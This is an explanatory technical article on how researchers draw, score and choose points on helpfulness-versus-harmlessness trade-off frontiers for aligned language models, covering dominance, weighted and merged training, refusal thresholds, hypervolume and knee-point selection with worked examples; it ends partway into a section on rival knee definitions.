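# Selecting and scoring operating points on alignment trade-off frontiers

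## What an alignment trade-off frontier is and how one is drawn

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a model to predict text and then train it further to behave the way people want. This second stage is called alignment. People want useful answers, but they also want the model not to help anyone do harm, and improving one of these qualities often worsens the other. An alignment trade-off frontier is the set of best available compromises between such qualities. Moving from one model on the frontier to another improves one quality only by giving up some of another.

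A single prompt can show the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model whose priorities a user can set, and asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals including deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear, and called hunting exciting. With equal weights, it gave a similar list but told the user to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

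Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example with higher stakes in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked two OpenAI models which battery, lead length and circuit resistance would reliably ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 meters away. A professional running a fireworks display might need to know this, but so might someone with a bomb. The older model, o3, gave the full specification. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, which is safer but less useful to an honest professional.

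### Operating points and dominance

An objective is a quality on which researchers score a model, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Higher scores are better unless stated otherwise. Scoring thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments to score responses on one objective. A configuration is one model with all its settings, including the priorities used in training, the checkpoint (the saved stage of training) and any threshold or filter around it. To score a configuration, researchers run it on a set of test prompts and average its scores on each objective. These averages are its operating point.

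*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of when one model dominates another. Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high as B on every objective and higher on at least one. The frontier, or Pareto front, consists of the operating points that no other available point dominates.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models refuse harmless prompts and how often they produce unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Lower is better on both. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.80% and 0.16%, while Llama-3-8B scored 11.12% and 0.30%. Qwen therefore dominates Llama, and someone who cares only about these two rates has no reason to pick Llama. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but went along with 29.71% of the toxic ones. Few people would choose it on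 those figures, but it is still on the frontier because it had the lowest over-refusal rate of the 21 models.

So dominance is a weak test. It rules out models that offer no advantage over some rival, but it can't separate good trade-offs from bad ones. A newer model doesn't always dominate the one before it, either. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

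The frontier also depends on which models are available. Better data or a better training algorithm could produce a model that dominates everything on today's plot. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the true frontier as unknown and defines it only relative to a training procedure. Researchers can plot only an estimated frontier, made up of the configurations someone has tested, and the scores may be wrong.

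### Producing the points

The direct way to get many operating points is to train many models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual alignment method, training adjusts a model so that a reward model gives its responses higher scores. With two reward models r₁ and r₂, a developer picks weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 and trains the model to maximize

w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ − β·(drift from the starting model)

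where the last term keeps the model from straying too far from sensible text. Then the developer changes the weights and starts again. A formula that turns several scores into one number is a scalarization, and this weighted sum is the simplest of them.

It also takes a lot of compute. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used only five weightings for this reason, and the five runs took 1,477 GPU hours. Five points make a sparse curve, and Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in the weights can change the resulting model a great deal, which calls for a fine grid. Lee and colleagues add an older finding from engineering that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points.

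Rame and colleagues proposed a method that needs less training. They train one model purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, both from the same starting model, and then average their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters, the merged model is (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂, and varying λ from 0 to 1 gives as many configurations as needed. Averaging works because the two models share a starting point and stay close to it. Otherwise, the average of two good models could easily be useless, since neural networks are highly nonlinear. In tests with LLaMA-7b on summaries, question answering and other tasks, the merged models scored above the straight line between their two parents. Where the researchers also trained separate models for a range of weightings, the two frontiers had much the same shape. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on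 an assistant task, however, separately trained models consistently beat merged ones. A later variant, *Bone Soups* (2025), trains the parent models on blends of the rewards instead of on pure ones, and reports clearly better results than plain merging on a summarization task.

A developer can also train a single model that takes the preference as an input. Yang and colleagues labeled each training prompt with the scores the reward models had given its response. After training, a user writes the desired scores into the prompt, and the model generates a response aimed at those scores. The most thorough version took 153 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time used by the separate runs. Lee and colleagues put the preference weights into the prompt in plain words ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow them. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared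 with 102 for eleven separate runs in the same setup. Zhong and colleagues inserted the preference weights directly among the model's parameters instead of in the prompt.

A developer can move a model along the frontier between refusing too much and refusing too little by adjusting a threshold. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every response with a marker, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The model opens with the refusal marker whenever the probability it assigns to that marker exceeds a threshold T, which the developer chooses. Raising T reduces both correct and mistaken refusals, and lowering it increases both. Trying many values of T traces out a curve from one trained model.

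Filters around a finished model do a similar job in commercial products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical parameters. Fable is open to the public and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable's cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some benign uses.

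Ordinary training choices also move the operating point. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, varied the share of refusals in the training data of five Arabic-capable models. When refusals made up 30% of the examples, ALLaM refused 94.7% of harmful prompts and 28.1% of harmless ones. At 5%, it refused 92.4% and 17.7%, respectively. When every example was a refusal, three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps. The stopping point also mattered. Between two checkpoints in one run, ALLaM's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 39.9% to 19.5%, while its rate on harmful prompts stayed above 92%.

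### What is on the axes

Papers on training methods mostly plot mean reward-model scores. Yang and colleagues averaged scores across 2,000 test prompts, and Lee and colleagues used test sets of about 3,000 and 8,500. Each curve has far fewer points. Lee and colleagues evaluated eleven weightings for each pair of objectives, and *MATO* (2026), a method that adjusts the weights while the model is writing, uses six, moving the weight from helpfulness to humor in steps of 0.2.

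Researchers who study refusals plot two rates. The benign refusal rate, B, is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful-prompt refusal rate, H, is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses different names for these rates and gives examples of the errors. Refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon raises B, and explaining how to rob a casino lowers H. A good model has a low B and a high H, so plotting 1 − B instead of B makes higher values better on both axes.

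The two rates come from separate sets of prompts, often of very different sizes. Zbib and colleagues used 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. Jain and colleagues used 379 queries that the model should answer and 1,000 that it should refuse, in some cases because the query was unanswerable rather than dangerous.

H also measures refusal, not harm. Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses and found 44 that failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively. Of these, 25 were harmful. Others were confused or irrelevant, or steered the user somewhere safe. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by grading the output itself. They took about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, generated four responses to each, and marked every response safe or unsafe. They then averaged helpfulness over the safe responses only, so an unsafe response doesn't count toward a model's helpfulness, however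 useful it is.

### Scoring methods and selecting points

Once the plot is finished, a researcher with a new training method wants to know whether its frontier is better than those of competing methods. Scoring a frontier means summarizing the whole curve in numbers that allow this comparison. Lee and colleagues, for instance, needed such numbers to compare their method with five others.

A company about to release a model has a different problem, which is selecting one point on a single curve to ship, or perhaps two, as with Fable and Mythos. Zbib and colleagues say that whoever deploys the model should set a target based on their own costs before choosing a configuration. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2025) make a related distinction across the whole field between searching a huge space for good solutions and evaluating a short list of alternatives.

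The method with the better overall score can be the worse choice for a particular deployment. For example, one method might produce much better models than another at the permissive end of the curve and slightly worse ones at the cautious end. The first method would score higher on most overall measures, but a children's education company that will only deploy a very cautious model should still prefer the second.

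### The exchange rate behind every choice

To see what selecting involves, take five configurations with invented scores between 0 and 1. None of them dominates another.

| Configuration | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness lost per unit of harmlessness gained, moving from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.20 | |
| b | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 |
| c | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85 |
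| d | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.13 = 1.77 |
| e | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.30 / 0.07 = 4.29 |

The last column gives the exchange rate, which is the helpfulness lost per unit of harmlessness gained. The rate is 0.29 from a to b and about fifteen times as high from d to e.

Let k be the value someone places on a unit of harmlessness, measured in units of helpfulness. That person should pick the configuration with the highest helpfulness + k × harmlessness. If k is 1, the totals for a to e are 1.15, 1.40, 1.43, 1.33 and 1.10, so c is best. At k = 0.5 the best configuration is b, and at k = 3 it is d. A step toward safety raises the total whenever k is larger than the exchange rate for that step.

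We can also infer a range of exchange rates from the point someone chooses. Someone who picks c over b gives up 0.17 of helpfulness for 0.20 of harmlessness, so they must value a unit of harmlessness at 0.85 units of helpfulness or more. They also chose not to go on to d, so they can't value it at more than 1.77. These bounds hold even if they never thought about exchange rates and picked c because its answers looked about right. In the weighted sum used in training, this range corresponds to putting between 46% and 64% of the weight on harmlessness.

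A configuration can be undominated and still not be the best choice at any constant exchange rate. A sixth configuration at (0.74, 0.64) would be an example. Nothing in the table dominates it, but moving to it from b gives up 1.22 on one axis per unit gained on the other, while moving on from it to c gives up only 0.55. Anyone willing to leave b would therefore do better to go all the way to c. Such a point sits in a dent in the frontier. Configurations a to e have no dent, because the rate rises at every step.

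How much we can infer about people's values from their choice of model depends on the shape of the frontier. Falcon-3-7B, one of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, produced no unsafe content on the borderline benchmark but refused 9.47% of harmless prompts. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen adds about 0.02 points of over-refusal for each point of harmful compliance removed, while moving from Qwen to Falcon adds about 54. Nearly everyone would choose Qwen from these three, so we can infer almost nothing about their values from that choice. Other choices are closer. Zbib and colleagues trained one of their Qwen models further on pairs of better and worse responses, and its benign refusals fell by 4.9 points while its refusals of harmful prompts fell by 2.9. That is an improvement only for someone who thinks one point of H is worth less than about 1.7 points of B.

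Developers who never draw a frontier still choose an exchange rate between objectives. According to *One Model for All* (2026), standard training from human feedback "implicitly commits" to one average preference that the developer has chosen. He and Maghsudi (2025) observe in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* that when a method uses explicit weights, the choice of weights has a large effect and is often subjective. The rate can also be implicit in a reward formula. Yuan and colleagues train on a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1. With this reward, a small gain in safety is worth h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, where h and s are the response's current helpfulness and safety scores. For a response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5, the rate is 1.8. If safety rises to 1 and helpfulness stays the same, the rate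 falls to 0.9.

Every selection rule implies a trade-off rate, but rules differ in where that rate comes from. Geometric rules derive it from the frontier itself, using the area under the curve or the point where the curve bends most sharply. Rules based on stated preferences derive it from weights or target scores that people supply. A safety-floor rule selects the most helpful configuration that meets a minimum harmlessness score, so its rate depends on where someone sets that minimum.

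## Scoring a frontier by the volume it dominates

Hypervolume is the area of the plot that a method's operating points dominate. With three or more objectives it is a volume, hence the name. It is one of the most widely used scores for a whole frontier, and the best argument for it starts from not knowing what users want. A team that trains a family of models often can't tell who will use them or how much helpfulness those people would give up for harmlessness. It can't score the family by its best member, because which member is best depends on those preferences. It can still prefer a family with good compromises all along the frontier to one with five versions of nearly the same compromise. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) argues that when preferences are unknown or hard to quantify, it is natural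 to cover the frontier with diverse language models and let people choose afterwards.

Hypervolume here is the fraction of all points between 0 and 1 that at least one model matches or beats on every objective. We can think of each point as a user with minimum requirements, such as a helpfulness of at least 0.6 and a harmlessness of at least 0.7. A method can serve that user if one of its configurations meets both requirements. If every pair of requirements is equally likely, the hypervolume is the share of users whom the method can serve.

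### Computing the area

The area needs a fixed corner to start from, called the volume reference point. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, give the formal definition for scores where lower is better. Turned round for scores where higher is better, it is

H(S) = Λ({q : r ≤ q ≤ p for some p in S})

where S is the set of operating points, r is the corner, Λ stands for area or volume, and ≤ must hold on every objective. Each operating point spans a rectangle from the corner to itself, and H is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once.

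The easiest way to find the area dominated by configurations a to e, measured from the corner (0, 0), is to cut it into vertical strips. Each strip's height is the best harmlessness score among configurations at least as helpful as the strip's right edge.

| Helpfulness range | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 (e) | 0.1425 |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.88 (d) | 0.2640 |
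| 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.75 (c) | 0.1725 |
| 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.55 (b) | 0.0935 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 (a) | 0.0200 |

The strips add up to 0.6925, so the five configurations could serve about 69% of the imagined users.

A configuration's exclusive contribution is the area that would disappear without it. For b this is a rectangle with sides of 0.17 (from c's helpfulness to b's) and 0.35 (from a's harmlessness to b's), so its area is 0.0595. The others contribute 0.020 for a, 0.046 for c, 0.039 for d and 0.0105 for e. The five contributions add up to 0.175, only a quarter of the total area, because at least two configurations dominate each remaining point.

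These contributions measure the area a configuration adds to the others, which can differ a lot from the area it dominates alone. A single configuration's area is its helpfulness times its harmlessness, the same product that Yuan and colleagues used as a training reward. Configuration c has the largest, at 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51. But the best pair is b and d. Their rectangles have areas of 0.4675 and 0.396 and overlap by 0.2475, so together they cover 0.616. The best pair that includes c is b and c, which covers 0.6035. A company choosing two models by hypervolume would therefore ship b and d, even though it would choose c if it shipped only one.

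Finding the best subset gets hard when there are many candidates, but a simple shortcut works well. It starts with the best single configuration and repeatedly adds whichever one increases the area most. Here it selects c and then b, which together cover 98% of the best possible area for two configurations. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the shortcut always reaches at least about 63% of the best possible area for a set of the same size. This guarantee holds because a configuration never adds more area to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it.

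### Pareto compliance

Set A of operating points dominates set B if, for every point in B, A has a point at least as good on every objective, and the reverse isn't true. A score is strictly Pareto-compliant if it always gives the dominating set the higher value. Hypervolume has this property as long as the corner lies below all the points, because A then dominates all the area that B does and some more. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2018) describes hypervolume as the only common score with this property. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise found the property only in hypervolume and scores based on it.

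Most natural ways of scoring a frontier fail this test. For configurations a to e, the average scores are 0.616 for helpfulness and 0.666 for harmlessness. If the developer deletes a and e, the averages rise to 0.660 and 0.727, although users have lost two options and gained none. Hypervolume falls from 0.6925 to 0.662. Counting the points on the frontier also fails, because one excellent configuration can dominate ten mediocre ones. So does measuring how evenly the points are spaced, because bad configurations can be evenly spaced too.

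Pareto compliance guarantees only that if method A has a larger hypervolume than method B, B's frontier doesn't dominate A's. A's frontier may not dominate B's either, because the two can cross. When they do, the method with the larger area that it alone dominates gets the higher score.

Scoring by dominated volume assumes that users' requirements are spread evenly over the plot, so that as many users are content with a harmlessness below 0.2 as insist on more than 0.8. Configuration a's exclusive contribution comes entirely from users who want a helpfulness between 0.85 and 0.95 and would accept almost any level of harm. Few companies would plan for a customer base like that. An even spread is reasonable when a developer knows nothing about its users, but a developer who knows anything about them can do better, for instance with the expected utility metric, which averages over an explicit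 distribution of preferences.

The other common complaint about hypervolume is that it takes too long to compute. With two objectives, a computer only has to sort the points and add up strips as in the table. With three, it cuts the volume into slabs and works out the area of each slab's base. Each further objective adds another layer of slicing, which Guerreiro and colleagues note typically multiplies the running time by the number of points. The best algorithms for two or three objectives take time proportional to n log n for n points, and the fastest available program for four objectives takes time proportional to n². Friedrich and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no exact method can run in polynomial time as the number of objectives grows.

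None of this matters much for a plot with eleven points and two objectives. A developer with twenty objectives and thousands of checkpoints can estimate the volume by drawing random sets of requirements and counting the sets that at least one model meets in full.

### Where volume-maximizing points settle

Researchers long disagreed about where a fixed number of configurations would lie on the frontier if a developer placed them to maximize the hypervolume. Some expected them to concentrate where the frontier curves a particular way, some expected them to concentrate at the two ends, and others expected them to be well spread out. *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) answers this question for two objectives.

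Their argument concerns one point between two neighbors. Moving it along the frontier changes only its exclusive rectangle, so in the best arrangement that rectangle is as large as the neighbors allow. If b moves toward more helpfulness, its rectangle gets wider but shorter. The gain and the loss cancel where the frontier's exchange rate at b equals the rectangle's width divided by its height. In the example this ratio is 0.17 / 0.35 = 0.49. The rates on either side of b are 0.29 and 0.85, so b is in roughly the right place. Hypervolume thus implies an exchange rate at every point, and the positions of the neighboring points determine that rate, not users.

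On a straight frontier the exchange rate is the same everywhere, and the best points are equally spaced. On a curved one, an exact answer is probably out of reach, but Auger and colleagues derived what happens as the number of points grows. Only the slope matters. Along the frontier, the density of points is proportional to

√s / √(1 + s²)

where s is the steepness of the slope. Density peaks at s = 1, where the frontier runs at 45 degrees and a unit of one objective costs a unit of the other. Where the price is ten to one in either direction, the formula gives 45% of the peak density. The researchers checked this by computing near-optimal placements on a test problem with 10, 100 and 1,000 points. The match was close at 1,000, and placements of 50 points on several other problems showed the same pattern.

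Auger and colleagues conclude that hypervolume emphasizes knees, the bends in a frontier that decision makers tend to find interesting. This holds only for the plot as drawn. Stretching one axis changes which part of the curve runs at 45 degrees, but Friedrich and colleagues observe that the points that maximize hypervolume keep their relative positions.

Friedrich and colleagues also asked how well these placements serve the user they serve worst. They measured this with δ, the smallest factor such that every point on the true frontier has a chosen point within that factor of it on every objective. If δ is 1.02, then whichever frontier point a user prefers, it beats some chosen point by no more than 2% on either objective. On straight frontiers and one family of curved ones, maximizing hypervolume gives the best possible δ when the set must include both ends of the frontier. On a frontier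 shaped like a quarter circle, twelve volume-maximizing points had a δ of 1.025, and the best possible was 1.021. The results were much worse on lopsided frontiers that bend inward toward the corner. With three points on these, the gap appeared to grow without limit as one axis was stretched. Hypervolume is therefore a good stand-in for coverage on well-behaved frontiers, but not on lopsided ones that bend sharply inward.

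### How the corner affects the ends

The corner doesn't affect the exclusive contributions of points in the middle of a two-objective frontier, because neighbors bound their rectangles on both sides. The rectangles of the two end points extend to the edges that the corner sets, so their contributions depend on it. Moving the corner from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.20), the lowest score on each objective among a to e, leaves the contributions of b, c and d unchanged and reduces those of a and e to zero.

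That second corner is the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each objective along the frontier. Auger and colleagues proved that placing the corner slightly beyond the nadir point isn't always enough to bring the ends into the best arrangement, contrary to a common belief. In one standard test problem, where both scores run from 0 to 1 and lower is better, their proof guarantees one end a place in the best arrangement once the corner lies beyond 3 on the axis where that end scores worst. The other end never gets a place, wherever the corner is. This happens when the exchange rate grows without limit toward the end, so that backing off slightly always gains more area than it loses. A safety frontier might look like this near the point where a model refuses almost everything and the last bit of harmlessness requires giving up an enormous amount of helpfulness.

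Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues found no agreement on where the corner should go (*How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, 2018). For a single test problem, different studies had placed it at the nadir point or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it. They propose a rule based on a straight frontier with two objectives. With μ evenly spaced points, the corner should lie 1/(μ − 1) of the frontier's range beyond the nadir point, which is 25% for five points and 10% for eleven, because all the points then contribute equally. The end points have too little influence on the score if the corner is closer than this and too much if it is farther away.

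The corner's position can have a far larger effect when there are more objectives. Ishibuchi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to place 50 points on a flat, triangular three-objective frontier. Every point landed in the interior when the corner was at the nadir point, and 49 landed on the edges when the corner was ten times as far out. They then scored 1,001 evenly spread points on a five-objective frontier of the same family. Each of the five extreme points contributed nothing with the corner at the nadir point, but 625 times as much as an interior point with the corner 50% beyond it. On a frontier with the opposite orientation, moving the corner affected only the extreme points, and at 50% they contributed only five times as much as the rest. Anyone scoring a frontier with many objectives would therefore need to know its shape before choosing the corner, and the shape is usually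 what they are trying to find out.

### Training models to maximize hypervolume

Hypervolume can also serve as a training objective. Mukherjee and colleagues' HaM (Hypervolume maximization Method) trains several models together so that they cover as much area as possible.

HaM first scores each model on each objective. For harmlessness, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each response in a fixed dataset, multiplies it by that response's harmlessness reward, and averages the results. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to the responses with high rewards. These averages are negative, so the method adds a constant z, divides by z, and replaces anything below zero with zero. The constant therefore sets the corner, so a model whose average is below −z contributes no area.

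With two models and two objectives, the training goal is the area of two overlapping rectangles:

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − min(u₁, u₂) × min(v₁, v₂)

where u and v are a model's results on the two objectives. This is the calculation that gave 0.616 for b and d. The first two terms push each model toward the frontier, and the last one pushes them apart, since a second copy of the same model adds nothing. Training the models separately on different weighted sums has no such term, so two runs can end up in nearly the same place.

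For K models the formula follows the inclusion-exclusion principle. It adds the area of every single rectangle, subtracts the overlap of every pair, adds back the overlap of every three, and so on:

H = Σ (−1)^(|S|−1) × Π_j min_{k in S} v_kj

Here the sum runs over every non-empty group S of models, the product runs over the objectives j, and v_kj is model k's result on objective j. The number of groups grows from 31 with five models to more than a million with twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random estimate that takes less computation for large K, but they didn't need it because they mostly used five models. They did estimate the results from small batches of data, and they prove a bound on the resulting sampling error.

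HaM uses one shared network, the backbone, with five output layers called heads, because five full language models would take five times the memory of one. The backbone turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and each head converts that list into its own probabilities for the next word. The heads learn to respond differently. For example, when a user asked how to reach Kim Kardashian because he wanted her to be the mother of his child, the more helpful head generated an offer to try, while the more harmless head generated questions about how old he was and how long he had been thinking about this.

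The researchers tested HaM on two models from the open OPT family, with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained both on 5,000 prompts with existing responses. In a third set-up, they also trained the small model for two more rounds, each adding 500 prompts with newly generated, high-reward responses. They compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues' method of writing desired scores into the prompt, and with separate models trained on fixed weighted sums.

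Across four tasks with three set-ups each, HaM's frontier dominated the Rewards-in-Context frontier in eight of twelve comparisons, and the weighted-sum frontier also in eight. HaM did best on harmlessness and humor, where its frontier dominated the other two in all three set-ups. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it dominated both only with the small model and no extra rounds. With the large model it didn't dominate Rewards-in-Context, and after the extra rounds no method dominated any other. HaM's frontier with eight heads clearly dominated its frontier with four.

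Mukherjee and colleagues made these comparisons by plotting the frontiers and checking which dominated which, without comparing hypervolumes. This test is demanding and fairly independent of HaM's training objective, since HaM trains on the area of reward-weighted probabilities while the plots show the rewards of generated responses.

A more serious limitation is that the plots don't show each model's average over all prompts. The researchers sorted 200 test prompts into clusters of similar prompts and plotted one point for each combination of a model and a cluster. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on both objectives for prompts about cooking, and 0.3 and 0.5 for prompts about drugs. If the two clusters are equally large, its operating point is (0.6, 0.7). The plot would show a point at (0.9, 0.9), which could lie on the frontier even though no model achieves those averages. A company can't deploy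 a model only on the prompts that suit it, so the points on this frontier aren't options it can choose between. HaM's wins are evidence that training for area produces good and varied responses, but they don't show what any one of the five heads would score across all of a developer's users.

### How alignment papers use it

Hypervolume can also steer the training of a single model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. After each training step, their method tests the current checkpoint and works out its contribution ΔH to the hypervolume of the best checkpoints so far. It then multiplies the rewards in the next step by

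0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔH)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds no volume and approaches 2 for very large contributions. A contribution of 0.0595, the same as b's, would give 0.59. The developer still chooses the weights on the three objectives, and the multiplier only strengthens training when the checkpoint adds volume.

Lu and colleagues compared hypervolume-guided weighting with fixed weights on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using three training algorithms and three weightings. In four of the nine cases, the hypervolume-guided run had better averages on all three objectives. In one of those four, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% while the average response shrank from 701 tokens to 619. Results in the other five cases were mixed. These figures are averages over each frontier, and such averages can rise when a frontier loses good points. Lu and colleagues warn that better averages don't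 guarantee a better frontier. They also plot the full frontiers for one of the algorithms, and in those plots the guided runs dominate under two of the three weightings.

More often, researchers use hypervolume to compare finished frontiers, and they choose the corner to suit the comparison. *APEX* (2026), a method for aligning image generators, uses the scores of the untrained base model as the corner in its main results. The volume is then easy to interpret as improvement over the base model. However, a configuration that scores below the base model on any objective contributes nothing, even if it gains on the others. If the base model in the running example scored 0.60 on both objectives, only c of the five configurations would count, with an area of 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012. To track progress during training, *APEX* instead sets the corner at scores from early in the run, so that the large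 gains at the start don't obscure the later ones.

Lee and colleagues place the corner at the lowest score that any of the compared methods reached on each objective, minus 10% of the range. Ishibuchi and colleagues' rule would also give 10% for the eleven weightings used here, but Lee and colleagues measure the range across all the methods instead of along one frontier. One very poor method can therefore move the corner for all of them and so change which method scores highest.

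In its own paper, MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 10.59 for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over five training runs. Bone Soups had 9.48, rewarded soups 8.79, Panacea 7.72 and Rewards-in-Context 6.60. The standard deviation across runs was 0.32 or less for every method, so MAESTRO's lead is clear. On a summarization task that scored summary quality and faithfulness to the original, MAESTRO got 1.478 and Bone Soups 1.470. That result is a tie, since MAESTRO's runs varied by 0.11. Hypervolumes can't be compared between the two tasks because they are areas in different units.

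Lee and colleagues report a second score next to hypervolume, called the inner product. They ask the model for a weighting of the objectives, score the responses with the same weighting, and average the results over all the weightings. On the summarization task, *Panacea* had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, 0.790, and the highest inner product, 0.670. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which request produced which point, so a model can score well on it and still respond to a request for faithfulness with the wrong point on its frontier. The inner product does depend on how well responses match requests, but because it is an average, it can be high even when some users are badly served. *Panacea* had the widest gap between its best-served and worst-served weightings, 3.14, and its worst-served weighting scored lower than any other method's.

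## Choosing the knee of the frontier

Hypervolume scores a whole family of models, but a company usually ships only one or two of them. *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (Jiang, Huang and Li, 2026) points out that a decision maker eventually deploys a single solution. Engineers often pick the knee, the place where the frontier bends most sharply. *Finding Knees in Multi-objective Optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) argued that the most interesting points are those where a small improvement in one objective would make another much worse.

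Configuration c fits this description. Moving from c to d gives up 1.77 units of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained, and moving from c to b gives up 1.18 units of harmlessness for each unit of helpfulness gained. From each of the other four configurations, at least one move gains more than it loses. For example, moving from b to c gives up 0.85 units of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained, and moving from d to c gives up 0.57 units of harmlessness for each unit of helpfulness gained.

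The main argument for choosing the knee is that people who disagree about the exact value of harmlessness may still agree to stop at c, because going further in either direction sacrifices a lot of one objective for a small gain in the other. Nobody has to state a weight, which most people find hard. Cuate and Schütze (2020), in *Pareto explorer for finding the knee for many objective optimization problems*, call knees promising candidates when no preferences are available, since they represent the best trade-off at least locally.

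The knee can also be a good hedge when the developer doesn't know how users weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose a user's satisfaction is a weighted average of the two. If the developer ships c, the worst-served user cares only about helpfulness and gets 0.68 instead of a's 0.95, a shortfall of 0.27. The worst shortfall is 0.40 for b, 0.50 for d, 0.75 for a and 0.80 for e, so c limits the loss from guessing the weights wrong.

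Looking only for the knee can also save computation. In *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization*, Heidari, Qing and colleagues (2022) found good knees on standard test problems with about 200 evaluations. To map the two-objective frontiers, they ran an evolutionary algorithm for 200 generations with 200 candidates each, but in some cases the knee search found a slightly better knee. This saving would matter a lot if each evaluation meant training a language model.

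### The distance rule

In the original definition, the knee is the point that lies farthest beyond a straight line between the two ends of the frontier. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2020) traces this rule to a 1999 paper by Das. Because the objectives may have different units, the user first rescales each one to run from 0 at its lowest score on the frontier to 1 at its highest.

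For a to e, helpfulness runs from 0.15 to 0.95 and harmlessness from 0.20 to 0.95. The rescaled scores are therefore

x = (helpfulness − 0.15) / 0.80

y = (harmlessness − 0.20) / 0.75

This puts a at (1, 0) and e at (0, 1). The line between them is x + y = 1, and a point's perpendicular distance from it is (x + y − 1) / √2. Dividing by √2 doesn't affect the ranking, so x + y − 1 is enough. It comes to 0.34 for b, 0.40 for c and 0.28 for d, which makes c the knee.

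*Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Chiu, Yen and Juan, 2016) starts from pairwise comparisons instead. One point beats another if moving to it gains more in total than it loses, with each gain or loss measured as a percentage of that objective's range. Moving from b to c gains 26.7% of the harmlessness range and loses 21.3% of the helpfulness range, so c beats b. The paper proves that the overall winner is the point with the smallest Manhattan distance to the ideal point, an imaginary point with the best score on every objective. This distance is the sum of the shortfalls on each objective. For c the shortfalls are 0.34 and 0.27, which add up to 0.60 before rounding, compared with totals of 0.66 for b and 0.72 for d. With two objectives the total is always 2 − (x + y), so this rule and the distance rule choose the same point.

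Chiu and colleagues also prove that their rule is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is 1 divided by its range. In the example the weights are 1/0.80 and 1/0.75, so a unit of harmlessness counts for 1.07 units of helpfulness. A developer who uses the rule makes the same choice as someone with k = 1.07, even if they never chose a value for k. Chiu and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody has to supply these weights. Branke (2008), in *Consideration of Partial User Preferences in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, cautions that scaling by ranges assumes the ranges are equally important, and that people usually ignore scaling as a form of preference. The ranges also depend on which configurations are plotted, and dropping e would move the knee to b.

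### Rival definitions

Heidari and colleagues note that the knee has no unique definition, and the alternatives don't all select c.

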